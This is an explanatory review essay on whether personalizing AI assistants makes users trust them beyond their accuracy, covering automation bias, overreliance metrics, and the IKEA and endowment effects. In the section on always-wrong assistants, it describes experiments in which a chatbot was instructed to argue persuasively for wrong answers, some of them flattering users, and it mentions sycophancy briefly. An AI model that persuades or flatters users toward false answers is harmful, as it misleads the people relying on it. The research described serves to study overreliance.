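# Does personalizing an AI make users trust it more than its accuracy justifies?

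## When trust in an AI exceeds its accuracy

Personalizing an AI assistant means fitting it to one user. People give ChatGPT or Gemini a name and a manner, write instructions that apply to every conversation, correct its mistakes and let it keep notes on past chats. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have begun to study whether personalization leads people to believe an assistant, or act on its answers, more than its accuracy justifies.

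In a typical case, a bookkeeper at a small firm might spend some months setting up an assistant, describing the firm's products, explaining how she likes her tables, and telling it to admit when it doesn't know. In the first weeks she checks its figures against the ledger. By the sixth month she copies them straight into her reports. She may be right to do so, because the assistant may make fewer mistakes now that it has the firm's details. It may also make just as many as before, and she has stopped checking because it feels like hers. An onlooker could not tell which was the case, and she probably couldn't either.

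Some people customize an AI because they want one they can trust. In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 169 people who had set up their own AI, most often on ChatGPT. The most common motive was more useful help (83%), but 24% cited trust, and some of them hoped to avoid constant checking. One had instructed the AI to "double check and triple check" its answers against credible sources. Afterwards, several people felt more confident in the answers because they had set the tone, values, sources or boundaries themselves, and one believed the answers were over 90 percent accurate. Skjuve and colleagues did not test the assistants, so it is unclear whether that belief was correct, or whether an instruction to triple check reduces errors or only reassures the person who wrote it.

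### Who does the fitting

A user can personalize an AI by writing instructions, or the company's software can infer her preferences from her behaviour and adjust without asking. S. Shyam Sundar and Sampada Marathe of Pennsylvania State University drew this distinction in experiments with an online news site, which the university described in *Privacy top concern as users customize, personalize online experiences* (2010). They called changes by the user "customization" and tailoring by the system "personalization". Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a guide to how current assistants adapt to people, use "personalization" for both. The broader usage is more convenient, with customization as the part the user carries out and system-led personalization as the rest.

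Early experiments with a news site suggested that customization by the user and automatic personalization work differently. "Power users", who were at ease with technology and liked to control it, enjoyed the site more when they customized it. Other people preferred the version that automatically rearranged its menu to match what they had read on one earlier visit. These less expert users also rated the tailored stories as better journalism, although matching a reader's interests does not make a story better reported. In a second experiment, Sundar and Marathe used a privacy notice to tell users that the site either "may use" or "will not use" their browsing data. When privacy was assured, the preferences reversed, with power users more willing to hand over control and the others preferring to customize. This suggests that personalization may not have one general effect.

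Whether personalization improves an assistant depends partly on how it works. As Sampson and Bogen explain, custom instructions are text that the software adds to every prompt. Long-term memory stores facts or summaries from old conversations and supplies them to the model later. User modelling condenses a person's behaviour into a profile that accompanies the prompt. None of these methods changes the underlying model, and developers seldom retrain a model for one person. Giving an assistant a name and a dry sense of humour therefore doesn't make it better at tax law, though access to a user's accounts from last year may well help it with this year's.

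### Trust and reliance

Engineers encountered misplaced trust in autopilots and factory controls long before chatbots existed. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and made a distinction that most later work keeps: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as a person's expectation that something will help achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

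Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions, with other factors also having an effect along the way. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Our bookkeeper may doubt her assistant but copy its figures anyway because the report is due at five.

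*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) separates trust in an assistant's competence, roughly whether it will get things right, from trust in its alignment, roughly whether it will serve the user's interests. Customization could raise either one. A person who has customized an assistant may feel that it serves her interests, but her agreement with a questionnaire item such as "I trust this assistant" will not show whether she also expects its arithmetic to be correct. *Generative Confidants* (2026), on people who turn to AI for emotional support, raises a related worry that active customization may produce a familiarity that resembles trust without being a sound basis for it.

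*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found almost no correlation between how much people trusted a chatbot and how much they said they checked its answers. The study surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, largely young students in technical fields. About 37% agreed that they generally trust the chatbot's answers, and 67% that they double-check before acting on them. The correlation between the two ratings was .01, with a 95% confidence interval from −.15 to +.17. A weak link may still exist, because each measure was a single self-reported item, which tends to weaken the measured correlation, and the correlation moved to −.12 when Pyae dropped five people who had ticked the same box throughout.

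Records of behaviour are also incomplete. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used an AI classifier to sort 368,644 exchanges in which a user had replied to a checkable answer from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. They counted the rest as accepting the answer, but a user who moved on without comment may have checked it elsewhere. The transcripts also don't show whether the chatbot was right, so they can't show whether accepting its answer was a mistake.

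In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) gave each of 57 people one of two health-search assistants that differed in warmth and formality. They measured clicking on sources, relying on answers and trusting the assistant as separate outcomes, since a persona might change one without changing the others.

### Measuring the mismatch

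The calibration gap puts a number on misplaced belief:

calibration gap = believed accuracy − actual accuracy, on the same tasks

The gap between a user's trust in an AI and the AI's accuracy is positive when the user overtrusts it and negative when the user underrates it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses "calibration gap" for a slightly different measure, the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, based on the probabilities it assigned. In its experiments, people also overestimated how often GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, both now old models, answered multiple-choice questions correctly.

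The words "on the same tasks" matter in the definition because someone whose overall estimate of an AI's accuracy is about right can still be badly wrong about the hard questions, where she most needs help. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and staff at a German institute four mathematical problems of rising difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest, where belief that the solution was correct exceeded accuracy by 34.6 points. The size of that gap is a rough indication, because the study had no control group and its last wave had only 23 participants.

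Two further measures describe what the user does:

overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, and believes the AI is 90% accurate. Her calibration gap is 90 − 80 = 10 points. Her underreliance is 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. Her overreliance is 14 ÷ 20, or 70%. Suppose she then personalizes the assistant and accepts 17 of the 20 wrong answers, though the answers themselves stay the same. If the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one, her own score also changes.

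| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 5% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 85% |
| All answers accepted | 90% | 93% |
| User's own score | 82 | 79 |

Overall acceptance rises by only 3 points, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise, but overreliance rises by 15. The user goes from doing slightly better than the AI alone, which scores 80, to doing slightly worse.

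What happens to the calibration gap depends on the assistant as well as on her:

change in gap = change in believed accuracy − change in actual accuracy

If personalization raises a user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy from 90% to 95% while its actual accuracy stays at 80%, the gap widens from 10 points to 15. If the firm's details help the assistant reach 85%, the gap stays at 10 points, and the improvement justifies all of the added trust but not the original excess. At 88%, the gap shrinks to 7 points. If another user had believed the AI was 70% accurate when it was 80% accurate, a 10-point rise in trust would make her estimate correct even if the AI didn't improve. A finding that personalization raises trust therefore doesn't show harm on its own.

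When an assistant becomes more accurate, a user can accept a larger share of its wrong answers but fewer wrong answers in total. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the assistant gives 15 wrong answers per 100 instead of 20. A user who accepted 14 of the 20 and now accepts 12 of the 15 has gone from 70% to 80% overreliance, but she accepts two fewer errors.

A sensible user can still show high overreliance. Suppose she believes, correctly, that the AI is 80% accurate, and she knows nothing about the subject. Her best policy is to accept every answer. Her calibration gap is then zero, because her trust matches the AI's accuracy, but her overreliance is 100%, because she accepts every wrong answer. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study were close to this position. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.6 at telling the models' right answers from the wrong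 ones, while the models' own confidence scored about 0.75 or better. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of those same cases. Because a single group's high overreliance may reflect only the difficulty of the questions, the more informative comparison is between people with a personalized assistant and similar people without one.

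Experimenters often use simpler measures, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, explain where these fall short. Plain agreement with the AI includes every case in which the user would have given that answer anyway. The switch fraction avoids this by counting how often people abandon an initial answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, the share of the distance towards the AI's figure that a person moves:

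weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, receives a suggestion of 60 and settles on 55, her weight of advice is 0.75, because she moved three quarters of the way to the suggestion. This doesn't show whether she was right to move. Ibrahim and colleagues add that all these measures fit long chats poorly, since an answer may be half right, the user may keep one paragraph and discard the next, and advice about a career or a marriage has no correct answer to check it against.

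### What a decisive study would need

To find out whether personalization makes people trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a personalized or non-personalized version, show both groups the same outputs, use questions with known answers, and count the errors each group accepts.

Random assignment matters because people who choose to customize an AI are unusual. Of the 1,071 people who took Skjuve and colleagues' survey, 858 did not pass the screening question about having personalized an AI in a lasting way. People who personalize an AI may have liked and trusted the technology to begin with. Experience also complicates the comparison, because trust may grow with use. New users of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, let it run with fully automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced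 users give it more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The product also improved over the same period. Our bookkeeper, too, might have stopped checking after six months with an assistant whose settings she had never changed.

When both groups see identical outputs, the assistant's accuracy is the same for both, so any difference in the calibration gap is a difference in belief. The outputs have to match in style as well as content, because Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at spotting wrong ones. Fixing the outputs makes the experiment less realistic, since personalization outside the laboratory does change the answers. Sometimes it improves them, and sometimes it makes them worse, as when it encourages sycophancy, an AI's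 tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. An experiment with fixed outputs isolates the psychological effect, but only a separate test of the assistant can establish whether that effect is larger than any real improvement in accuracy.

When questions have known answers, researchers can plant errors in an assistant's responses and see whether people accept them. Experiments on unpersonalized assistants already do this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), one experiment ended with the assistant arguing against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), a deceptive assistant replaced the helpful one without telling participants, and accuracy dropped to around 20% when they had not watched the relevant part of the video. To study personalization,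 researchers could use either design and let half the participants set up the assistant first.

If one group chooses the assistant's name, tone and instructions and the other receives a standard version, the groups use different assistants, which could itself explain a difference in trust. A yoked control solves this by pairing each participant who customizes an assistant with one who receives the same version. If Ana chooses a terse assistant called Max, Ben gets the same Max, and both see the same answers to the same questions. If the participants who chose accept more errors than their partners, the difference can't come from the versions themselves. It could still come from how well the assistant suits each person, because Ana chose hers to suit herself and Ben had no say in his. To separate the effect of choosing from the effect of a good fit, experimenters need another group that receives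 assistants matching their stated preferences without choosing them.

Many studies also try to explain an effect with statistical mediation, which estimates how much of the effect occurs through an intermediate feeling. For example, customizing an assistant might make people feel that it is theirs, and that feeling might raise their trust. This would fit the IKEA effect, in which people value a thing more because they have put work into it. Suppose customization raises felt ownership by 1 point on a seven-point scale, and each extra point of ownership is associated with 0.3 points more trust among people in the same group. The indirect effect is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 points. If the customizers' trust is 0.4 points higher in total, the remaining 0.1 points came about in some other way.

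Randomly assigning customization does not establish that a feeling of ownership increases trust, because the experimenter did not randomly assign that feeling. People who like gadgets may report both more ownership and more trust. An indirect effect can also appear when the two groups trust the assistant equally, because customization may raise trust through ownership but lower it in another way, such as by showing users the assistant's limits during setup. A researcher can then truthfully report that customization "increased trust through ownership" even though the people who customized the assistant trusted it no more than those who did not.

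## Overreliance on assistants that are not personalized

People often follow an assistant that is wrong even when it is not personalized, and any effect of personalization adds to this overreliance. Psychologists were measuring the same tendency in cockpits and hospitals long before chatbots became common.

### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied what they called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on the system's wrong advice although other information contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

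Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick published the classic experiment in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Skitka explains in *Automation*, her report on the work for NASA, that the aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail and told them the gauges were always right.

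Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with a computer aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

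These students underrated the aid but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so their calibration gap was about −13 points. Skitka also found that students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it.

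Professional pilots did no better in simulated flights. Aviation Today reported that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

Hospitals had similar trouble with computerized records and diagnostic software. Medical writers still cite Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review of automation bias. One article that cites it, PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, describes a nurse who noticed that the display on a drug cabinet disagreed with the patient's medication record and believed the display. The patient received diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure, instead of the epilepsy drug Dilantin, and by the next morning had dangerously low blood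 pressure and a slow pulse.

Estimates of how often clinicians follow a system's wrong advice vary widely. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians changed a correct decision to the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a far larger effect among 27 radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The 6% seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the system was right, so the two results are closer than they look. The mammogram study also made the first ten suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and then made 12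 of the next 40 wrong.

### An assistant that is always wrong

A chatbot, unlike a warning light, can argue. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* reports four experiments in which Cameron Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to discount a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, and the researchers instructed it to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had assigned. The researchers warned participants that the advisor might be wrong and told them to think critically.

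In the first four conversations, the assistant built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it argued against each participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people changed their answer.

Participants saw the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment (123 students) but never in the second (128 students). Both experiments ended on a question the participant had been very unsure about, and the assistant was right for about half of the participants. The third experiment (420 students) assigned feedback at random and ended on the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer on that question. The table gives the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer in the last conversation.

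| Final question | Correct answers shown? | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure of | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure of | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

People who got feedback followed the misleading assistant much less than the helpful one. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce how often people followed the assistant, since the 10-point difference in the last row is well within chance. On a two-choice question, a user who knew that an assistant was always wrong could get every answer right by picking the other option.

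The rows need different yardsticks, because someone who is nearly guessing may switch without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimated that background rate as:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

Confidence runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. In the first experiment, average confidence on the last question was about 0.2, which gives a 40% chance of switching anyway, so the 61% in the top row is less dramatic than it looks. In the third experiment, that chance was under 3%, which makes the 48% in the bottom row more troubling. Because the assistant was always wrong there, the 48% also directly measures overreliance. Nearly half of the participants gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of.

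Conversation accounted for much of this. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation with the assistant switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message stating its answer. Across the experiments, people were also more likely to switch when the assistant's first message flattered them, but flattery may not have been the cause because the researchers didn't assign it at random.

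In the fourth experiment, American adults recruited online made decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. When they disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, they switched to GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. After GPT-5 had given four correct answers, they switched to its answer 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. People followed GPT-5 without first needing to build up trust in it, and evidence of its mistakes reduced their reliance.

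Participants' trust in the assistant only partly matched how much they relied on it. When they received feedback, they rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong assistant's advice in real life at 2.5 out of 7, against 4.1 for the always-right one, and they also followed it less. Yet they had just followed the always-wrong assistant 61% of the time. Timing may explain some of this mismatch, because participants rated the assistant after learning the answer to the fifth question, so they had seen one more result than when they made the decision. This doesn't apply to the second experiment, where nobody received feedback. Participants in that experiment rated the always-wrong assistant's mistakes as more frequent, at 4.0 out of 7 compared with 3.0 for the always-right one, but followed both equally often.

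These rates could be higher than in normal use, because an ordinary assistant isn't designed to mislead and may back down when a user objects. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, and had five short chats in one sitting rather than months of experience.

People seem to rely too much on AI advice even when money is at stake. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) ran an interactive experiment in which participants' decisions affected their pay. Participants facing an uncertain choice tended to follow the AI's advice even when it contradicted the information they had about the situation, or their own judgment, and they often harmed themselves and third parties by doing so. Their overreliance is harder to excuse than that of someone who knows nothing about a subject and sensibly accepts every answer from a fairly accurate AI, because they had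 reasons to doubt the advice.

### Questioning answers in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, users questioned 29% of answers in Biswas and Lin's transcripts, but very unevenly. Among conversations with at least five replies to checkable answers, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than help with writing (5%), perhaps because users can see at once that something is wrong when a program won't run. If so, technical users get some of the feedback that made people more careful in the experiments.

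The 29% can't serve as a rate of healthy scepticism, because someone who replies "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that may have made the mistake. The transcripts also make it hard to check answers against outside sources. About 32% of the answers invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Biswas and Lin also had to leave out every answer that received no reply, so the data exclude a user who copied a wrong figure into a spreadsheet and closed the window. Users had chosen to share many of the conversations publicly, so those conversations may be unusual. Some users may well have customized their chatbot, so the records are not a clean baseline for unpersonalized assistants.

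### Ignoring good algorithms

Economists have also found many people who rely on algorithms too little. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) surveys experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds no general tendency to trust or distrust algorithms. Depending on the setting, people may avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake (algorithm aversion) or prefer its judgment to a person's (algorithm appreciation).

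Some of the underuse leads to worse decisions. In one experiment in the survey, managers made hiring decisions themselves instead of delegating them to an algorithm that would have done better, because they overestimated their own skill at recruitment. They delegated more once they had seen their own errors. In Ghana, an AI that screened applicants for teaching jobs did better alone than with human evaluators, who ignored its recommendations and went back to their own grading methods.

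Distrust of machines is only part of the reason people hesitate to rely on AI. In another experiment that Irlenbusch describes, participants were reluctant to hand decisions to a better-performing agent whether it was human or artificial, which suggests that they wanted to keep control. Showing people how well the AI performs makes them rely on it more but rarely removes their wish for control. Experienced workers may also have good reason to hold back if they will be blamed for the mistakes of a system they don't fully control. Personalization could affect this reluctance because it gives users some say over the system. Researchers have tested this kind of control by letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts.

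Confidence partly explains why these findings differ from those of the chatbot experiments. The managers, who thought they were good at hiring, resisted. Time pressure made participants in a forecasting experiment less sure of themselves and more willing to use the algorithm. In the chatbot experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that the assistant would persuade 82% of people who were right but only 50% confident, and 60% of those who were right and 90% confident. However, confidence is a poor guide to who should resist, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were no less susceptible to persuasion, and those who liked effortful thinking were slightly less so.

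Reliance probably also depends on whether people delegate a decision or only take advice on it. Someone chatting with an assistant keeps the final say and may feel that she reached the conclusion herself. A manager who refuses to let an algorithm choose her staff could therefore still accept its arguments about each candidate.

### How much room is left for personalization

An experiment is unlikely to show that personalization makes more people accept a wrong answer if most people already accept it without personalization. In the second row of the table, 89% of participants followed an assistant that had been wrong four times, so personalization could raise that rate by at most 11 percentage points.

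Suppose personalization persuades half of the people who would otherwise have resisted. Reliance would then rise from 89% to 94.5%. With one decision per person, a researcher would need about 390 people per group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting that difference. Starting from the 48% in the last row, reliance would rise to 74%, and about 50 people per group would be enough. Jones and colleagues' second experiment had between 35 and 50 people per group. A study of that size on questions people know little about would very probably fail to detect an effect of personalization on behaviour, even an effect this large.

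Questionnaire ratings of trust have more room to rise than reliance does. Participants who followed the misleading assistant 89% of the time rated its reliability at only 3.9 out of 7. An experiment that measured both could therefore find that personalization raised trust but not reliance, and researchers might conclude that the extra trust was harmless even though reliance had almost no room to increase. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting errors in questions that participants can answer well on their own, or by recording how much participants' confidence changes as well as whether they switch answers.

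People who underuse a good algorithm could come to rely on it much more, but that may be an improvement. A manager who customizes a hiring tool and then stops overruling it will make better decisions if the tool is better at hiring than she is.

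## Valuing what one has built or owns

Someone who sets up an AI assistant puts work into it and may come to feel she owns it. Consumer psychologists have found that work and ownership each make people value ordinary objects more, and researchers often use these findings to explain why personalization might raise trust. The original experiments measured what people would pay for storage boxes, paper frogs and coffee mugs, but did not test whether valuing a thing more leads people to believe it more.

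### The IKEA effect

Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, offered 52 students the chance to buy a plain black storage box. Randomly chosen students first assembled the box from a kit, while the others inspected an identical ready-made one. Each student then bid the most she would pay. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. A bid affected whether a student bought the box but not the price, so it was best to bid exactly what the box was worth to her. Builders bid 78 cents on average, 63% more than the 48 cents the others bid. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.5 for the others.

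The researchers deliberately chose a dull box with nothing to customize, so builders couldn't have valued it for suiting their tastes. Three more experiments with real money followed.

| Product | Participants | Average bid on one's own finished work | Average bids for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 for a ready-made box |
| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 by other people for the same origami; $0.27 by other people for experts' origami |
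| Small Lego model | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42 for a partner's model; $0.43 for one's own after taking it apart |
| Storage box | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 for a box left two steps short of completion |

People valued their own origami nearly five times as highly as other people did, and almost as highly as others valued the work of experienced folders. In the Lego experiment, students bid against a partner for both of their models and offered twice as much for their own. When they had to take their model apart before bidding, the difference shrank from 42 cents to 14, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Students who stopped two steps short of finishing a box bid less than half as much as those who finished, although they had the remaining pieces and could easily have completed it.

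Norton and colleagues' conclusion that labour adds value only when it succeeds goes slightly beyond their results. The last experiment had no group with a ready-made box, so it shows that unfinished work adds less value than finished work, but not that it adds none. The 14-cent difference might be real but too small to detect with 40 people. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the samples were small and bids varied widely.

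### The endowment effect

People also value a thing more when they own it, even if they did no work to get it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to about half of 59 students. Owners stated the lowest price they would accept, and the rest stated the highest price they would pay. The median selling price was $5.75, and the median buying price was $2.25. Because chance decided who received a mug, about half the mugs (14 or 15) should have been traded if ownership made no difference, but only six were.

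Kahneman and his co-authors ran another experiment with 77 students to test whether buyers had offered little because they disliked spending their own money. They added a group of "choosers", who owned no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Sellers would also leave with either a mug or the money, but their median value was $7.12, compared with $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. Most of the gap between sellers and buyers therefore came from owners' reluctance to give up their mugs. The researchers attributed this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

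The IKEA effect isn't simply this reluctance to sell, because the students who built storage boxes didn't own them and were bidding to buy them. Norton and colleagues also argued against ownership as the explanation by pointing out that students who built a Lego model and took it apart bid less than those who only built it, despite having handled it for longer. This counts against mere contact as the cause, but it is weaker evidence against a feeling of ownership, since someone may feel that a Lego helicopter she built is hers without feeling the same about a pile of bricks.

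### Why work might add value

Psychologists have proposed effort justification, a sense of competence and psychological ownership as explanations of the IKEA effect. Each would lead to a different prediction about personalized AI.

Effort justification means valuing an outcome more to make sense of the trouble it took. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through an embarrassing initiation before joining a dull discussion group liked the group more than women who had an easier start. If this explains the IKEA effect, users should value an assistant more the harder it was to set up. However, Norton and colleagues point out that every woman got into the group, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when effort fails.

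Mochon, Norton and Ariely instead emphasized competence. People who complete a task feel capable, and they value the product as evidence of their ability. On this account, a long setup would make users value an assistant more only if it ended up working as they intended.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not it legally is. It develops when people control a thing, know it well and invest themselves in it. Users could come to feel this way about an assistant with little effort, for example by choosing its name and using it every day.

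Studies have not settled why people place a higher value on things they have made. In *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) tested 103 participants with loom bracelets and again found that people would pay more for what they had made. Their results pointed to psychological ownership as the mechanism. But in a study of children that Tsumura and Yamada (2023) describe in *Can IKEA effect promote empathy for agents?*, the effect appeared at about age five, was no larger when children worked harder, and could not be explained by feelings of ownership alone.

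### Replications and publication bias

The largest summary of this research is a University of Wisconsin dissertation. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 55 studies with 5,454 participants, covering products from T-shirts and milkshakes to music playlists and mobile apps. Across the 45 studies that measured valuation, the average effect was d = 0.57, where

d = (average among makers − average among others) ÷ standard deviation

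If valuations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.57 means the average maker values the product more than about 72% of non-makers do. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 0.69, but individual results varied far more than chance would explain.

The true average is probably smaller. When researchers publish everything, small studies scatter evenly around the average. In this literature, few small studies found weak effects, and two statistical tests confirmed the imbalance. Pelled then used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many studies are missing and what the average would be if they were included. Adjusting for 13 missing studies reduced the effect to 0.38, which would put the average maker above about 65% of non-makers. The corrected figure is rough, because trim-and-fill assumes that unpublished studies caused the imbalance, but real differences between the experiments can produce the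 same pattern.

Customization made no overall difference in the meta-analysis. The effect was 0.58 in studies where people made design choices and 0.56 where they only assembled something. For digital products, the closest comparison to an AI assistant, the effect was 0.63 with customization and 0.29 without, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Making something also increased the feeling of ownership, with an effect of 0.85 across 13 studies. In studies where it increased ownership more, it also tended to increase valuation more. Pelled suggested that ownership may be the real cause and effort just one way to produce it, which would make the IKEA effect a form of the endowment effect. But the studies differed in many other ways, so this pattern can't prove that ownership is the cause. How much people liked a product did not predict the effect on its value.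 If liking a product and being willing to pay for it don't reliably go together, a researcher can't safely treat either as a substitute for trust.

### Building a robot and training a Tetris player

In *Psychological importance of human agency* (2016), Yuan Sun and S. Shyam Sundar, who also ran the news-site experiments on customization, tested whether the IKEA effect extends to machines. They randomly assigned 80 students to set up a small humanoid robot or watch someone else do it. They also told half the students to expect a robot for practical tasks and half to expect one for social interaction. According to Penn State's *Some assembly required to boost robot ratings*, setup involved adding a battery and preparing the programming software, which a researcher demonstrated to the control group. Everyone then spent five to ten minutes getting the robot to say greetings and dance.

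Students who set up the robot tended to rate both it and the interaction more highly. Feelings of ownership and accomplishment accounted for the higher ratings, while the perceived burden of the process lowered them. Sundar told Digital Trends that self-assembly led to worse ratings among people who found it "difficult, exhausting and time-consuming".

Because these influences oppose each other, the overall effect depends on how the setup goes. If ownership and accomplishment each add 0.3 points to a rating and the burden of setup subtracts 0.4, the rating rises by 0.2 points. If a clumsier setup doubles that loss, the rating falls by 0.2 points, even though people feel as much ownership and accomplishment as before.

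The harm from a difficult setup is also moderate evidence against a simple version of effort justification, in which more trouble leads to more appreciation. The evidence is no stronger than that because the researchers didn't randomly assign difficulty, and students who disliked the robot may have remembered the setup as more tiresome than it was.

None of this tested whether people believed the robot was accurate, because a robot that says hello and dances gives no answers that could be wrong. Tsumura and Yamada's own experiment didn't test this either. Building a Lego robot increased people's empathy for it, whether they worked alone or with a partner, but people can empathize with a robot without thinking it knows anything.

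*Positive Interactions With Intelligent Technology Through Psychological Ownership* (Dalangin, Gordon and Roy, 2024) came closer to answering the question because it measured both trust and performance. About 350 people trained an AI to play Tetris by watching it place blocks and pressing one key to encourage a move or another to discourage it. They trained one AI for ordinary Tetris and another for a sideways version. The researchers had designed most of the system in advance, and they compared it to a meal kit, which leaves the cook to finish a dish that is hard to spoil.

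Before training their own AI, participants rated how trustworthy they found AI in general on a five-point scale. Afterwards they rated the AI they had trained. In ordinary Tetris, ratings rose by 1.24 points among participants who said they would choose their own AI over a pre-trained one, and by 0.53 among those who preferred the pre-trained one. In the sideways version, ratings rose by 0.70 points among those who preferred their own AI and fell by 0.41 among the others. Participants whose trust rose more tended to be more satisfied, but the increase in trust had no detectable relationship with how well the AI played.

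Trust that ignores accuracy is only one possible explanation for this. The design kept most of the AIs from playing very badly, so their scores may have varied too little to affect trust. In the sideways version, for which the system was less well suited, trust rose less or fell, so participants may have noticed the larger differences in quality. Dalangin and colleagues measured ownership by participants' preference for their own AI, but that preference could equally reflect a judgment that their own AI played better. Everyone trained an AI, so there was no comparison group to show that training caused the increase in trust. The change in ratings is also hard to interpret, because someone might distrust AI in general but think a Tetris-playing program is harmless and competent.

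### From valuing to believing

The builders paid more for their boxes, but they may not have believed that the boxes held more. Norton and colleagues didn't ask them to estimate how much the boxes held, and the builders might have answered as accurately as anyone else.

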